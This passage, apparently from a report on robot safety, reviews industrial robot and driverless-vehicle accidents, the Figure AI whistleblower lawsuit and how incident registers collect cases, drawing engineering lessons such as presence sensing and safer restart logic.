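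A jury found Litton, which designed and built the system, liable for negligence, and the court awarded $10 million. Litton settled for less without admitting fault, then tried to recover the money from Ford. Litton argued that Ford had not sent Williams to its training and had let him enter while the lockout system was off. If the lockout would have kept the vehicles from moving, using it would almost certainly have saved Williams, regardless of what had gone wrong with the controls.

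But the courts never decided whether the lockout was off. They ruled only that Litton could not pass the cost on to Ford. In the state supreme court's lead opinion in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Levin (1989) calls the machine "malfunctioning" but doesn't explain what was wrong with it. The case therefore establishes that an automated vehicle killed a man who had gone in to deal with a fault, but not why the vehicle moved.

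Posch describes two later deaths in which workers crossed a barrier. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a fence instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the robot's power. He then started the robot by accident, and his colleagues didn't know how to turn it off. In 1984 an American die-casting worker crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, three weeks after a one-week robotics course. OSHA's *Robotics* describes how the back of the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole.

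Both men bypassed the switch at the barrier's proper entrance by entering somewhere else. A sensor covering the whole floor could have stopped the robot wherever they came in. The 1984 death also shows that a part of the robot that does no work, such as the back of the arm, can endanger a person. A filter like AEGIS would not prevent this because it covers only the gripper.

### A forklift that restarted by itself

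In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old worker at a water bottling plant. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) reconstructs the accident from preliminary data. The forklift carried pallets around the warehouse and stopped whenever its sensors detected an obstacle. Investigators believe that events went as follows:

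1. A strip of torn plastic wrap, stuck to the raised forks, entered the sensors' field. The forklift stopped and sounded an alarm.
2. The worker bent or knelt under the forks to remove the plastic, without pressing the emergency stop. The sensors did not cover the place where he was.
3. With the plastic gone, the forklift resumed its task. The forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover.

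A colleague who heard noises over the radio found him slumped over the vehicle. The forklift then started moving again, and the colleague halted it with the emergency stop.

The manual told workers to press the emergency stop before clearing an obstacle, after which the forklift would have needed a manual reset. Other employees said that plastic strips often triggered the alarms. The investigators recommended training, refresher courses and spot checks. These may help, but a worker's life would still depend on remembering one step in a routine task.

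A better fallback would probably have changed the outcome. After every obstacle, the forklift could have waited for the worker to restart it manually from a position with a view under the forks. It could also have lowered its forks before anyone approached, provided the space below was clear. Instead, it restarted when its sensor field was empty, which showed only that the plastic was gone. Any robot that restarts automatically, even after stopping only because someone walked past, needs sensors that can detect whether the person has left or has knelt down beside it.

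A control can also fail by accepting an unintended command. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes a worker who wore a demolition robot's remote control at his waist. As he moved the robot's power cable, the control bumped against the robot, which moved and pinned him against a wall. The robot was not in emergency stop mode. A control that works only while the operator holds down a separate switch would probably have prevented the movement. The same risk arises when people steer robots remotely to record demonstrations or to help after an alarm.

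### Workers inside a running cell

Three short accounts from OSHA's files describe people who entered robot cells to fix or adjust something. In The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, a worker troubleshooting a laser on 5 February 2019 entered the machine and closed its interlocked door. The robot arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines.

An interlock normally stops the machine while the door is open. In this case the door was closed with someone inside, so the interlock would not have stopped the machine. It's unclear why the worker closed the door, what started the arm or what stopped it. A sensor inside the cell could have detected the worker. A rule that the machine can't start until everyone who went in has returned a personal key could also have prevented the accident.

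The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a death on 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots, then asked the operator to restart them to check the repair. The worker watched two complete cycles without incident. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area, and the robot came down and pushed the worker's head onto a probe.

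The robot may well have made the same movement in all three cycles. If so, a runtime monitor trained to predict task failure probably would not have raised an alarm, because the only unusual thing was the person. Detecting the person, or running the test at reduced speed with a stop switch in the worker's hand, would have been more likely to protect the worker. Watching two cycles is an even weaker safeguard with a learned policy like π0, which can produce a different movement on the third.

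In the last of the three accounts, The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot*, a worker went into a cell on 23 June 2017 to adjust guide rails. The robot started a cycle and pinned the worker against a conveyor, puncturing their chest. Layne recommends cutting and locking off the power for maintenance generally, and doing so would have prevented this injury. It would not have been enough in the 2018 case, where the worker wanted to see the robots moving.

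### A software change and an emergency stop that failed

On 24 May 2019, a worker was labelling pallets beside a driverless vehicle. The vehicle's software had excluded the area where she stood, but someone had changed it to mark the area as free. The vehicle set down a pallet of tiles there and trapped her between two pallets, dislocating and fracturing her hip. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, a colleague tried the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, "but it failed".

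A working emergency stop might have reduced the injury, though the vehicle may already have trapped her by the time her colleague reached the stop. Preventing anyone from removing a boundary without checking who works behind it is a more reliable remedy. These boundaries need to be protected from changes by well-meaning staff as well as by a learned policy.

A policy update could create the same danger without any change to the boundary. For example, a new version of a VLA might start putting boxes on the left of a table instead of the right. Both sides may be inside the permitted workspace, but workers will have learned to stand on the left. The vehicle in the 2019 accident apparently did what its new settings allowed, but the change was as dangerous to the worker beside it as a malfunction.

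### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for warning executives about its robots. Figure told CNBC that it dismissed him for poor performance, and called his allegations "falsehoods" that it would discredit in court. When Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* appeared, the company had not yet filed a response. The press accounts date from around the time of the filing and report no ruling, so the following are allegations, not findings:

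- In impact tests in July 2025, the Figure 02 robot produced twenty times the force at which people feel pain. Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.
- A robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee. It left a gash about 6 millimetres deep in the stainless-steel door.
- Another movement brought a robot within about 60 centimetres of kicking someone in the head.
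- Figure downgraded plans to certify an emergency stop, and removed a physical safety feature because the chief engineer disliked how it looked.

The force figures are hard to interpret because Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, which quotes the complaint, gives neither the body part nor the stiffness of the sensor. In the simple spring model, a sensor four times as stiff would double the measured force. If the pain threshold was 280 newtons, Fraunhofer IPA's example limit for the hand, twenty times that would be 5,600 newtons, about eleven times the force the institute measured when it doubled the speed of a Unitree G1's hand. The figures could still be right, and a court could check them against the test records.

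The blow to the refrigerator is weak evidence about learned policies because none of the press accounts identifies what was controlling the arm. It could have been Helix (Figure's own VLA), a conventional balance controller, a test script or a person steering remotely. With any of these, a faulty motor or joint sensor could have caused the error.

Gruendel pressed for an emergency stop. This makes sense for a robot that keeps thrashing, but it would probably have been too slow to prevent a single punch. A hand moving at 3 metres per second covers 50 centimetres in 0.17 seconds, which is faster than most people can react. Limits on the arm's speed and force would help more, as would keeping people out of reach of a blow or a fall. Gruendel says he also asked for more distance between staff and robots.

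Both sides have an interest in how the public sees these events. Gruendel is seeking damages, and investors had recently valued Figure at $39 billion. In June 2025 Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach" in a post, but the post was about its battery, so it does little to undermine his claims about the robot's movements.

### How cases enter the incident collections

Several organisations collect AI or robot incidents. They are useful for finding cases, but they have different rules for what counts.

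The Machine Record is a register of cases involving commercial physical robots. It accepts a case based on one document from a regulator or court, but a case based on news needs two independent websites. This is a sensible precaution, though two websites can still repeat the same original report. For example, Gizmodo took Figure's reply from CNBC, and so did Landymore in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*. The register also lets companies publish an unedited response.

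The OECD runs a monitor that groups news articles into events and uses AI to write the explanations. Its entry on the Figure case, *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks*, classifies the event as an "AI Incident" rather than a hazard, while stating that "the harm has not yet occurred". An injury count based on the monitor's incidents would therefore include a lawsuit in which nobody is said to have been hurt. The entry also describes the robots as controlled by AI, but this doesn't establish what controlled the arm that hit the refrigerator.

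The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and covers all kinds of AI. One entry is about a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. A researcher studying robots would have to separate the physical injuries from cases like this before counting incidents.

News coverage favours famous companies, humanoids and frightening details. CNBC, Bloomberg Law, Gizmodo and Futurism all reported on the Figure lawsuit, and Gizmodo compared it to *RoboCop*. But for the worker with ruptured intestines, The Machine Record lists only OSHA as a source. An increase in reports about humanoids could mean that they have become more dangerous, that more of them are in use or that journalists find them more interesting.

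### Why near misses stay inside companies

A near miss usually causes no death and leaves no hospital record or insurance claim. Schoonover and colleagues explain that Washington's investigators look for robot cases by searching the state's injury data and reading reports from its safety inspectors. If a robot hit a refrigerator instead of a person, the incident would be unlikely to appear in either source. The employer may hold the only record, and has commercial reasons to keep it private.

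Sometimes the employer has no record either. Gruendel alleges that Figure had no system for tracking near misses. He set up an anonymous survey for reporting them, but according to Landymore some employees preferred to tell him directly. The refrigerator incident became public because he lost his job and sued. An identical incident at another company might never have come out without a lawsuit.

The forklift death shows how much information can be lost this way. Workers had presumably removed plastic strips many times before, perhaps often without pressing the emergency stop, but only the fatal attempt led to an investigation. If they had cleared one strip a day for a year, there would have been one death in 365 attempts. At twenty a day, it would have been one in 7,300. The investigators' account doesn't include the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether the task was very dangerous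 or rarely went wrong.

A single case can still disprove an assumption. The 2019 laser accident, in which a worker was injured, showed that a closed door doesn't always mean an empty cell, and designers should look for the same weakness in cells run by a learned policy. How much to spend on fixing it depends partly on how often people get shut inside. To work that out, designers would need a log of every time it happened, including the times when the arm didn't move.
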